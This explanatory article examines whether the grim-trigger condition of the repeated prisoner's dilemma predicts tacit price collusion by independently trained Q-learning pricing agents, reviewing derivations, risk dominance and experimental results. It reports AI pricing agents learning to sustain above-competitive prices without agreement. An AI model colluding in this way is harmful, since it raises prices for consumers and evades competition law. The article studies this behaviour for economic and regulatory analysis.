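# Does the grim-trigger condition of the repeated prisoner's dilemma predict tacit collusion between independently trained AI agents?

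## Repeated price competition and agents that learn by trial and error

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each always gains by refusing to. When the same players meet repeatedly, game theory gives an exact condition under which the threat of permanent punishment makes cooperation worthwhile. Firms that compete on price face a similar problem, and many now use pricing software, some of which learns from its own results. The condition imperfectly predicts when such programs, trained independently of one another, will end up charging high prices. It identifies the combinations of payoffs and patience for which cooperation could be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play that neither side gains by leaving. Learning agents cooperate in only some of these cases, and they sometimes cooperate when the condition isn't met.

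### Two firms, two prices

Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each chooses a high or low price in every period. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma can serve as a pricing game with two prices. The table below uses the profits from their paper, and each cell gives the firm's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
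|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges high** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Firm charges low** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Undercutting a rival that charges the high price earns a firm 50 instead of 40, and matching a rival that charges the low price earns it 25 instead of 12. The low price therefore earns more either way, and two firms that both reason like this earn 25 each when they could have earned 40. Charging the high price is cooperating and charging the low price is defecting, so in the usual notation the payoffs are T = 50 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 40 for mutual cooperation, P = 25 for mutual defection and S = 12 for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that 2R exceed T + S, which holds here (80 > 62) and ensures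 that the players cannot do better by taking turns at undercutting each other.

Real firms have more than two prices to choose from, and economists describe such a market by two reference points. The static Nash price is the one firms would set if they met only once, where neither gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market that much of the later research reuses. In that market, a unit costs 1 to produce, the static Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. If both firms are restricted to these two prices, the demand formula again gives a prisoner's dilemma: each firm earns about 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 when both charge the Nash price, while a firm that undercuts alone earns 0.37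 and its rival earns 0.12.

Repetition changes the incentives because a rival can respond to a price cut. In the table, undercutting earns a firm an extra 10 today. If the rival then charges the low price for ever, the firm that cut first loses 15 in every later period. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.95, a profit of 40 next period is worth 38 today, and a profit of 40 every period for ever, starting today, is worth 40/(1 − 0.95) = 800.

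The discount factor can also be read as the probability that there will be another round. Laboratory experiments with people use this reading by ending the game after each round with probability 1 − δ, so a game with δ = 0.95 lasts 20 rounds on average. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was the last, nobody could punish a price cut in it, so both would cut. They would then have no cooperation left to protect in the round before, so they would cut there too, and so on back to the first round.

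The harshest simple response is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. A player gains nothing by defecting against it when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), a threshold of 0.4 for the table above. Both firms charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium, however high δ is. The condition therefore establishes that cooperation is possible, but not whether players will reach it.

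Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Competition law is difficult to apply to it because the law prohibits coordination between firms. In the UK, this means an agreement or a "concerted practice", according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the CMA, the national competition authority. When programs arrive at high prices on their own, enforcers may find neither. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) lists attributing intent and the standard of evidence among the problems enforcers face.

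Many economists define collusion more narrowly. Calvano and colleagues reserve the term for high prices supported by a scheme of rewards and punishments, and exclude those that result from a failure to optimise. High prices alone don't prove that a threat of punishment supports them. A program might charge a high price because undercutting would provoke a costly response, or because it has never learned that undercutting is profitable.

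### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. Researchers apply it to pricing by giving each firm its own program, which treats the rival's past prices as part of its environment. Each program starts with no model of demand and no instruction to collude.

The program keeps a table with a row for each state, which is a record of what both firms did recently, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. In the two-price game, an agent that remembers one round has four states (both high, both low, and the two mixed cases) and two actions, so its table has eight entries. With the 15 possible prices that Calvano and colleagues allow, one round of memory gives 225 states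 and 3,375 entries, and two rounds would give 50,625 states.

Memory is the number of past rounds an agent can condition its action on. An agent with no memory has a table with a single row. It cannot respond to what its rival has just done, so it cannot punish.

After each round the program revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[payoff + δ max Q(s′,·)]

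Here s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest entry in that state's row. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the payoff just received plus the discounted value of s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new estimate gets relative to the old one.

For example, take the table's payoffs with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both firms charged the high price last time. The program's entries for that state are 595 for the high price and 600 for the low price, so it charges the low price. The rival charges the high price again, and the program earns 50, the best payoff in the game. Suppose the best entry in the new state is 500, the discounted value of 25 per round forever. The fresh estimate is then 50 + 0.95 × 500 = 525, and the low-price entry falls to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 525 = 588.75. That is below 595, so the program will charge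 the high price the next time it is in this state, unless it is experimenting.

A successful price cut has thus lowered the program's estimate of the value of price-cutting. The calculation does not represent the rival's strategy or any threat. The result depends on the figure of 500, which came from earlier rounds. If the program had rarely visited that state, the figure might still be close to its arbitrary starting value.

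For this reason the program has to experiment. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry. Most pricing studies let ε fall over time. Kasberger and colleagues and Calvano and colleagues use ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds and β sets how fast ε falls. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a common choice for agents with one round of memory, the program acts at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. Bertrand and colleagues analyse a constant ε. When ε decays, play eventually settles, and the program stops improving its estimates for rarely visited states. Accidental price cuts never stop under constant exploration, so two grim-trigger players would soon punish each other with permanently low prices.

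Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee doesn't hold for two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. They may never settle on fixed strategies, and if they do, those strategies may not form an equilibrium. Researchers therefore run the simulation and check afterwards. Calvano and colleagues stop when neither program's best-rated action has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Many tests then use the frozen policy, which is the learned strategy with learning and exploration switched off.

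Q-learning is convenient for testing the theory because δ appears in the update rule, so the researcher can set it directly. An economist studying human managers has to guess how patient they are. Kasberger and colleagues set δ at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 and crossed those values with three levels of R (32, 40 and 48). Calvano and colleagues varied δ across almost its whole range.

However, the control is imperfect because δ also affects how fast the agent learns. Calvano and colleagues note that once estimates have settled, the latest payoff carries a relative weight of about α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, that is 0.75 per cent at δ = 0.95 and 7.5 per cent at δ = 0.5. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.5 makes the agent less patient, as intended, but it also gives new payoffs ten times as much weight relative to accumulated experience.

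A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. Researchers favour it because it has few parameters and each has a clear meaning. It is better suited to testing the mechanism of collusion than to forecasting outcomes in a particular market.

### Profit gain and the price-based index

Studies of the prisoner's dilemma usually report a cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. Pricing studies need a scale, and two are in common use:

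Profit gain = (average profit − static Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − static Nash profit)

Price-based collusion index = (average price − static Nash price) / (monopoly price − static Nash price)

The profit gain and the price-based index both equal 0 in the competitive outcome and 1 under full monopoly, but they differ in between. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market of Calvano and colleagues and found prices averaging about 1.775, which is 0.67 on the price-based index. If both firms charge exactly 1.775, the demand formula gives a profit gain of about 0.87, because profit hardly changes as prices approach the monopoly level. The profit gain of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report therefore describes much the same prices as an index of 0.67. The name of a measure doesn't reliably show which one is meant, since Eschenbaum,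 Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, use "collusion index" for a ratio of profits.

Small positive profit gains also need careful interpretation, because the programs choose from a fixed list of prices that may not include the exact Nash price. In the market Calvano and colleagues used, two firms that round the Nash price up to the next listed price already have a profit gain of about 0.12.

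### Trained side by side or trained apart

"Independently trained" can describe two quite different arrangements. Co-trained agents are separate learners that exchange no messages and share no table, but they learn against each other in the same market, often for millions of rounds. Separately trained agents come from different training runs and meet only afterwards. (The proofs by Bertrand and colleagues concern neither case, since a single table there chooses the actions of both players.)

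Prices depend heavily on whether the agents trained together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs and froze their policies. Agents facing the partner they had trained with scored 0.669 on the price-based index. When the researchers randomly re-paired them into 2,000 new pairings, the score fell to 0.134. Grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price in this market from a δ of about 0.4. All of these agents had δ = 0.95, so they were easily patient enough to collude, but they mostly did not do so with new partners.

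Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same breakdown earlier, with average play returning to the static Nash level. They attribute it to overfitting, because each program had adapted to the behavior of one opponent. When each program based its price only on its own last price, and so could not respond to its rival's behavior, collusion carried over to new opponents in some settings.

Kasberger and colleagues tried an arrangement in between, in which ten learners swapped partners throughout training. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in ten of their twelve combinations of δ and R.

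Which case resembles a real market depends on how firms use the software. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that firms train pricing programs offline, because random experiments with live prices are expensive, and that rivals' programs therefore start competing without having trained against each other. If the programs keep learning after launch, profits can recover. Calvano and colleagues also rematched their agents, with exploration off but learning still on. Profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds, and 20,000 rounds would last about two weeks at one price change a minute or more than two years at one an hour.

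## The grim-trigger constraint and the region where it allows cooperation

Suppose a firm's rival plays grim trigger. If the firm charges the high price in every round, so will the rival, and the firm earns R each time, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If the firm undercuts now, it earns T once. The rival then charges the low price forever, so the firm can earn no more than P in any later round, and those rounds together are worth δP/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting does not pay when

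R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, hence δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

As long as nobody has undercut, the firm faces the same comparison in every round, so a price cut that isn't worthwhile now won't be worthwhile in a later round.

The numerator, T − R, is what a firm gains in the round when it undercuts. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. In the two-price game the gain is 10 and the loss is 15, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 15) = 0.4. At δ = 0.3, undercutting is worth 60.7 in total and cooperating 57.1. At δ = 0.4 both are worth 66.7, and at δ = 0.95 cooperating is worth 800 and undercutting 525.

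Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the constraint in a simpler form by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by T − P. Defecting on a cooperator then pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Mutual cooperation pays r = (R − P)/(T − P), and cooperating with a defector pays −s, where s = (P − S)/(T − P). The constraint becomes

r + δ ≥ 1

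In a square plot of r against δ, the boundary is a diagonal, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in the half containing the corner where both equal 1. Schaefer measures how far a game lies inside this region by its shortest distance to the diagonal, (δ + r − 1)/√2, which ranges from 0 on the boundary to about 0.71 at that corner. A game with R = 40 (so r = 0.6) and δ = 0.95 has a distance of 0.39, a little over half the maximum. A game with R = 32 and δ = 0.75 is barely inside, with a distance of 0.02.

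### Why the threat is credible

A threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets two conditions for effective retaliation. The loss it imposes must be large enough to prevent price cuts, and retaliating must be in the firms' interest once a cut has happened. The inequality above covers only the first condition.

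Grim trigger also meets the other condition. Once somebody has undercut, each firm expects the other to charge the low price from then on, so its best choice is to charge the low price too. Charging the high price would earn it 12 instead of 25 in that round and gain it nothing later, because the other firm would keep charging the low price regardless. Schaefer checks this by sorting all possible histories into those with a defection and those without, and shows that when the constraint holds, no single departure from the strategy benefits a player in either group. Two grim-trigger players are then in a subgame-perfect equilibrium: neither gains by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including histories that would never occur if both followed it.

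Renegotiation could weaken the threat of punishment, because carrying it out hurts both firms. Each earns 25 during the punishment when it could earn 40, so both would gain by forgetting the offence and starting again, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, consider this problem for a laboratory experiment with the same T, P and S, three values of R (32, 40 and 48) and two values of δ (0.5 and 0.75). They find that in the five combinations where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, it can also survive renegotiation under most definitions of what that requires, because the players can use punishments, more elaborate than grim trigger, that leave no alternative both would prefer.

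### Why no other punishment does better

A player that always charges the low price earns at least P in every round, whatever its rival does. Grim trigger holds such a player to exactly P from the round after it first defects, so no strategy can punish it more harshly. So if grim trigger cannot sustain mutual cooperation in every round, no other strategy can.

Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates if and only if both players chose the same action in the previous round, so a price cut leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. A firm that undercuts such a rival earns T and then P instead of R and R, so the cut is unprofitable only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). With R = 40, that threshold is 0.67, compared with 0.4 for grim trigger. With R = 32, it exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough.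 Two agents can therefore be inside the grim-trigger region and still be too impatient to sustain cooperation with the strategy they have learned.

The constraint also applies only to mutual cooperation. Two players could instead take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Whoever is due to cooperate earns S in that round and T in the next, and prefers this to permanent mutual defection when δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), which is 0.52 for the payoffs used here, whatever the value of R. With R = 32, mutual cooperation needs a δ of 0.72, so at δ = 0.6 the players could sustain alternation but not mutual cooperation. Half their choices would be cooperative even though the game lies outside the region. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory studies, describes an experiment with people in which alternation could be an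 equilibrium but mutual cooperation could not. There was less mutual cooperation than in a similar game where it could be an equilibrium, and there were some signs of turn-taking.

### The folk theorem and the equilibrium that never goes away

The grim trigger can also sustain cooperation in repeated games other than the prisoner's dilemma. James Friedman showed in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the stage game, the single round they repeat. They cooperate until someone deviates, then play that equilibrium forever.

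Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proving that in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other can force on them when they respond as well as possible. The proof uses a temporary punishment. After a deviation, each player limits the other to at most the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either departs from the punishment, it restarts.

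*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proved that such strategies don't need a different penalty for every offence and every sequence of offences. A plan for normal play and one punishment for each player can support any outcome that an equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) can support. A player's punishment is the same whether the offence was large or small, and it restarts if the player tries to escape it. A program therefore doesn't need a detailed record of the past to punish effectively. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of memory is enough for grim trigger, because an agent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round will never cooperate again after the first defection.

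In the prisoner's dilemma, P is both the stage-game equilibrium payoff and the minimax payoff, so reverting to static play is the worst possible punishment. In markets with differentiated products, however, rivals can charge less than the static Nash price, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a temporary price war of this kind can support higher prices than a return to normal competition. Firms in such a market that fail the grim-trigger condition may still be able to sustain the target price with a harsher punishment, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for collusion to be an equilibrium.

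All of these results concern which outcomes players could sustain. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, because cooperating with a rival that always defects lowers a player's payoff by P − S in each round, with no later gain. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2, and many others, including full cooperation under grim trigger, appear at exactly 1/2. The set of equilibria grows abruptly there, but this gives no reason to expect an abrupt change in behaviour.

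In experiments, people cooperate more often when mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but how often varies widely. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, some of them single-round games. By the seventh game in a series, subjects cooperated in the opening round 14 per cent of the time where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49 per cent of the time where it could. Where it could, rates ranged from very low to almost 90 per cent.

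### The payoff missing from the constraint

S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, does not appear in (T − R)/(T − P) because the derivation assumes that the rival plays grim trigger, and a firm that cooperates with such a rival never earns S. A firm that isn't sure what its rival will do has to take S into account. People evidently do so, since in the survey's regressions, subjects cooperate less when they lose more from being defected on.

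Economists bring S back in by simplifying the choice to two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. Against an opponent that plays grim trigger, choosing grim trigger instead of always defecting gains

A = R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ)

Against an opponent that always defects, the same choice loses

B = P − S

because the player earns S instead of P in the opening round and P in every round after that. If the opponent plays grim trigger with probability p, then grim trigger is the better choice when pA ≥ (1 − p)B.

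Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice when p = 1/2, which requires A ≥ B. Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

R − (1 − δ)T − δP ≥ (1 − δ)(P − S)

δ(T − S) ≥ T + P − R − S, hence δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S)

This threshold is always higher than the grim-trigger threshold, since it requires A to exceed a positive number and not merely zero.

Risk dominance gives a yes or no answer. A graded measure is sizeBAD, short for the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. It is the value of p at which the two strategies are equally good:

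sizeBAD = B/(A + B) = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(R − P) − (1 − δ)(T + S − 2P)]

The formula applies when the grim-trigger constraint holds. Otherwise sizeBAD is 1, because always defecting is better however likely the opponent is to play grim trigger. A value of 0.8 means that a player should cooperate only if it thinks the opponent is at least 80 per cent likely to be playing grim trigger. At the risk-dominance threshold, the value is 0.5.

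The table below applies these formulas to T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, at the four values of δ that Kasberger and colleagues gave their Q-learning agents. Dal Bó and Fréchette report the same thresholds for their 2011 experiment.

| R | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | sizeBAD at δ = 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 0.9 | at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
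| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Only one of the twelve combinations, R = 32 with δ = 0.5, lies outside the grim-trigger region. Cooperation is not risk dominant in two of the combinations inside it, R = 32 with δ = 0.75 and R = 40 with δ = 0.5. In those two games, a cooperator needs to be more than 70 per cent confident that its opponent will cooperate, compared with only 3 per cent when R = 48 and δ = 0.95. The grim-trigger constraint alone does not distinguish between these three games.

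The grim-trigger constraint does not account for S. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, lowering S from 12 to 0 leaves the grim-trigger threshold at 0.4 but raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.61 to 0.70 and sizeBAD from 0.27 to 0.42.

Restricting the choice to two strategies is partly justified, because replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves the threshold unchanged. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so it earns the same as grim trigger against an opponent that always defects. A more serious limitation is that sizeBAD depends only on the ratio of B to A. Schaefer explains this with a model in which the more successful strategy spreads through a large population. If the share of grim-trigger players starts below sizeBAD, the population drifts towards universal defection, and if it starts above, towards universal cooperation. The population is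 like a ball on a hill with a valley on each side. sizeBAD gives the position of the hilltop but not the depths of the valleys, which Schaefer argues also matter when players make random errors, as exploring learners do.

Risk dominance predicts cooperation among human subjects better than the grim-trigger constraint does, but still imperfectly. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, subjects in their fifteenth repeated game cooperated in the opening round 63 per cent of the time where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 per cent of the time where it was not. But in two games with δ = 0.875, both with cooperation risk dominant, cooperation rates differed widely. By the seventh repetition, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in one game and roughly a third in the other, where players lost much more if they cooperated and their partner defected.

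### A threshold for every price

With many possible prices there are many possible collusive agreements, and each has its own threshold. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive them for two sellers with linear demand, as a source of hypotheses for experiments with language-model agents. Both sellers charge a target price above the static Nash price until one of them departs from it, and then both charge the static Nash price forever. The threshold has the familiar form:

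δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − static Nash profit)

The three profits replace T, R and P. Keppo and colleagues prove that the threshold rises with the target price, because a rival that charges more leaves more customers for a firm that undercuts it.

In this example, two firms each have a unit cost of 1 and sell 4 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. The static Nash price is 2, which gives each firm a profit of 2, and the monopoly price is 2.5. The table gives thresholds for four target prices between these two.

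| Target price | Profit per firm | Threshold if a firm can only cut to 2 | Threshold with the most profitable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.125 | 2.11 | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| 2.25 | 2.19 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| 2.375 | 2.23 | 0.375 | 0.403 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.500 | 0.529 |

The third column uses the assumption from Keppo and colleagues' model that a firm that leaves the target price must go straight to the static Nash price. That is rarely the firm's best option. Against a rival charging 2.5, the most profitable price in this example is 2.125, and allowing that cut raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.53. Restricting the firm to the Nash price therefore makes the threshold slightly too low.

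The minimum δ in a pricing game therefore rises with the price firms try to sustain, whereas the two-price game has a single cutoff. Firms with δ = 0.3 could sustain a price of 2.25 in this market but not 2.5, so prices halfway between the static Nash and monopoly levels would be consistent with the constraint and not a sign that collusion had partly failed. At 2.25 the firms already earn three quarters of the extra profit available from collusion, and the last quarter requires a δ about twice as high.

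### Missed price cuts and more than two firms

So far every price cut has met with certain punishment. Keppo and colleagues also consider a firm whose rival notices a cut only with probability ρ. If the rival misses it, collusion continues as though nothing had happened. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, their condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + ρ(R − P)]

The future loss is now weighted by the probability that it occurs. With R = 40, the threshold is 0.40 when the rival notices every cut, 0.57 when it notices half of them and 0.87 when it notices one in ten. If it never notices, the threshold is 1, so collusion is impossible for any δ below 1.

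A firm's temptation to cut its price depends on how likely its rival is to detect the cut, so a firm with excellent data on its competitor may still be the one that breaks the arrangement. Because both firms must satisfy the condition, they can collude only if the firm with less to fear, or less patience, is still willing to hold its price. Keppo and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms. If firms sometimes mistook a fall in demand for a price cut, grim trigger would eventually end collusion even when neither firm had cheated.

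More competitors raise the threshold too. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse n firms that sell identical products at the same unit cost. While they collude, each earns 1/n of the total profit π in every period. A firm that undercuts the others very slightly captures the whole market and earns π once, after which a price war reduces profits to zero. Holding the price is worthwhile when

π/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, hence δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

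The threshold discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. It does not depend on the target price, because a higher price raises the collusive profit and the reward for undercutting in the same proportion. Firms with discount factors above the threshold can sustain any price up to the monopoly price, while firms below it cannot sustain any price above cost. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that this all-or-nothing result is special to their simple case, and that more patient firms can generally sustain higher prices.

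At ordinary interest rates, most firms are far above these thresholds. If δ reflects only the interest rate, it equals 1/(1 + the rate per period). A firm that discounts at 5 per cent a year and resets its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9999, which would satisfy the condition even with 7,000 identical competitors. Nobody expects that many sellers to collude tacitly, because the calculation leaves out new entrants, missed price cuts and the chance that the market disappears, and coordinating a large group is itself difficult. For a handful of firms that reprice often, however, the constraint will usually hold easily, so whether they collude depends mainly on which equilibrium they reach, if any. A learning program's δ may be much lower than its owner's, since its designer chooses it.

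### What it would mean for the constraint to predict collusion

The claim that the constraint "predicts" collusion could mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

It could mean that agents do not cooperate outside the region. This version has the firmest basis in theory, since no strategy can make permanent mutual cooperation an equilibrium there. Agents that settled on high prices at a δ below the threshold would be evidence against it, but the researcher would have to rule out turn-taking, which has its own threshold. In a market with differentiated products, the researcher would also have to allow for punishments harsher than grim trigger. Even then, the theory describes players who have found their best responses, and a learning program may have stopped before finding one.

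A stronger claim is that agents do cooperate inside the region. The theory doesn't imply this, because always defecting remains an equilibrium there. Dal Bó and Fréchette note in their survey that economists often assume players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it, but the human data contradict that assumption. Testing the claim on algorithms requires games well inside the boundary as well as games close to it, since a failure to cooperate is much less surprising at a distance of 0.02 from the boundary than at 0.6.

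The claim could also be that cooperation becomes more common as δ and R rise, which Kasberger and colleagues adopt as their hypothesis for Q-learning agents. The constraint only divides games into two groups, so a gradual increase within the region needs a further argument. sizeBAD provides one because it falls as either δ or R rises, and in pricing games the highest sustainable price rises with δ. Agents could follow this pattern closely even if their cooperation begins far from the boundary, and the constraint would then correctly predict which changes encourage collusion but not where collusion starts.

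Finally, the constraint could correctly describe the mechanism, with high prices lasting because a threat makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw two requirements from the work of Friedman and Abreu: the response to a departure must serve to keep play on a prescribed path, and carrying it out must be in the punisher's interest. A test therefore has to examine what happens off that path, for example by forcing one agent to cut its price and recording the reaction. A loss from that cut is not enough to show deterrence, because another cut might have been profitable, and even the most profitable deviation must earn less than continuing to cooperate.

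## Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, inside and outside the region

Kasberger and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on the payoffs used above (T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12), so the thresholds already derived apply to their results. They combined three values of R with four of δ to make twelve games. For each game they trained 1,000 new pairs of agents with one round of memory and a learning rate of 0.15. Each pair trained together until neither agent's best-rated action had changed in any state for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then froze both policies and recorded how often the agents cooperated over 1,000 more rounds.

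Random exploration made up only a small part of this training. Kasberger and colleagues measure exploration by ν, the average number of times an agent reaches each entry in its table through random choices alone. In the main experiment ν is 20, and the exploration rate falls below 1 per cent within about 9,000 rounds.

The researchers also compared the agents with people. Earlier laboratory studies had covered eight of the games. For the other four, with R = 40 or 48 and δ = 0.9 or 0.95, they ran sessions with 240 participants, who each played up to 15 repeated games and changed partners between games.

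### Cooperation in the twelve games

| R | δ | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Q-learners' cooperation (%) | People's cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 8.15 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 18.54 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 8.97 | 36.42 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 37.77 | 51.62 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 20.82 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 59.63 |
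| 40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 39.12 | 79.73 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 55.35 | 82.51 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 2.75 | 45.13 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 31.07 | 68.15 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 66.05 | 88.91 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 60.03 | 87.84 |

No pair of agents cooperated in the only game outside the grim-trigger region, R = 32 with δ = 0.5. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for cooperation that grim trigger be an equilibrium, but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes from that one game. The agents also never cooperated in two games inside the region, R = 32 with δ = 0.75 and R = 40 with δ = 0.5, so whatever prevented cooperation in those games may also have prevented it outside the region.

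The evidence that the constraint is not sufficient is much stronger. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the discount factor is nearly twice the grim-trigger threshold and also exceeds the risk-dominance threshold. In this game, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the agents 0.35 per cent. The starting values in the agents' tables don't explain the agents' failure to cooperate, since the researchers tried six ways of setting them and cooperation never exceeded 0.5 per cent.

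Pairs differ widely around these averages. With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the mean cooperation rate is 39 per cent and the standard deviation is 45 percentage points. If every pair either always or never cooperated, the standard deviation would be 49 points, so most pairs must have settled near one extreme or the other. Identical programs playing the same game can therefore reach opposite outcomes, depending on the random choices they make while learning.

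Cooperation rises with both δ and R, as Kasberger and colleagues had expected, except at R = 48, where raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces cooperation from 66 to 60 per cent. The strategies that the agents learn explain this drop.

### Risk dominance and sizeBAD as predictors

Risk dominance separates the games where agents cooperated from those where they didn't better than the grim-trigger constraint does. The agents never cooperated in the three games where cooperation is not risk dominant, and cooperated at least occasionally in the other nine. In a regression that pools agents with one, two and three rounds of memory, cooperation is about 10 percentage points higher where grim trigger is an equilibrium and a further 21 points higher where it is also risk dominant.

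sizeBAD, the confidence in the opponent's cooperation that a player needs before cooperating is worthwhile, orders the games almost perfectly. From the largest sizeBAD to the smallest, the agents' cooperation rates are 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 9, 31, 38, 39, 66, 55 and 60 per cent. Distance from the grim-trigger threshold is a poorer guide. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, the discount factor exceeds the threshold by 0.23 and cooperation reaches 38 per cent. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, it exceeds the threshold by 0.42 and cooperation is only 3 per cent.

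However, the agents' cooperation stayed below 10 per cent until sizeBAD had fallen to about 0.2, even though cooperation becomes risk dominant at 0.5.

The experiment also cannot show whether sizeBAD works because it includes S. P and S are the same in all twelve games, so a lone cooperator always loses 13 and sizeBAD varies only with A, the total amount a player gains by cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent instead of defecting. Ranking the games by A therefore gives the same order as ranking them by sizeBAD. A is also the margin by which a game satisfies the grim-trigger inequality when both sides are written as total discounted payoffs, so the inequality can be used to rank these games, but not if we test only whether it holds.

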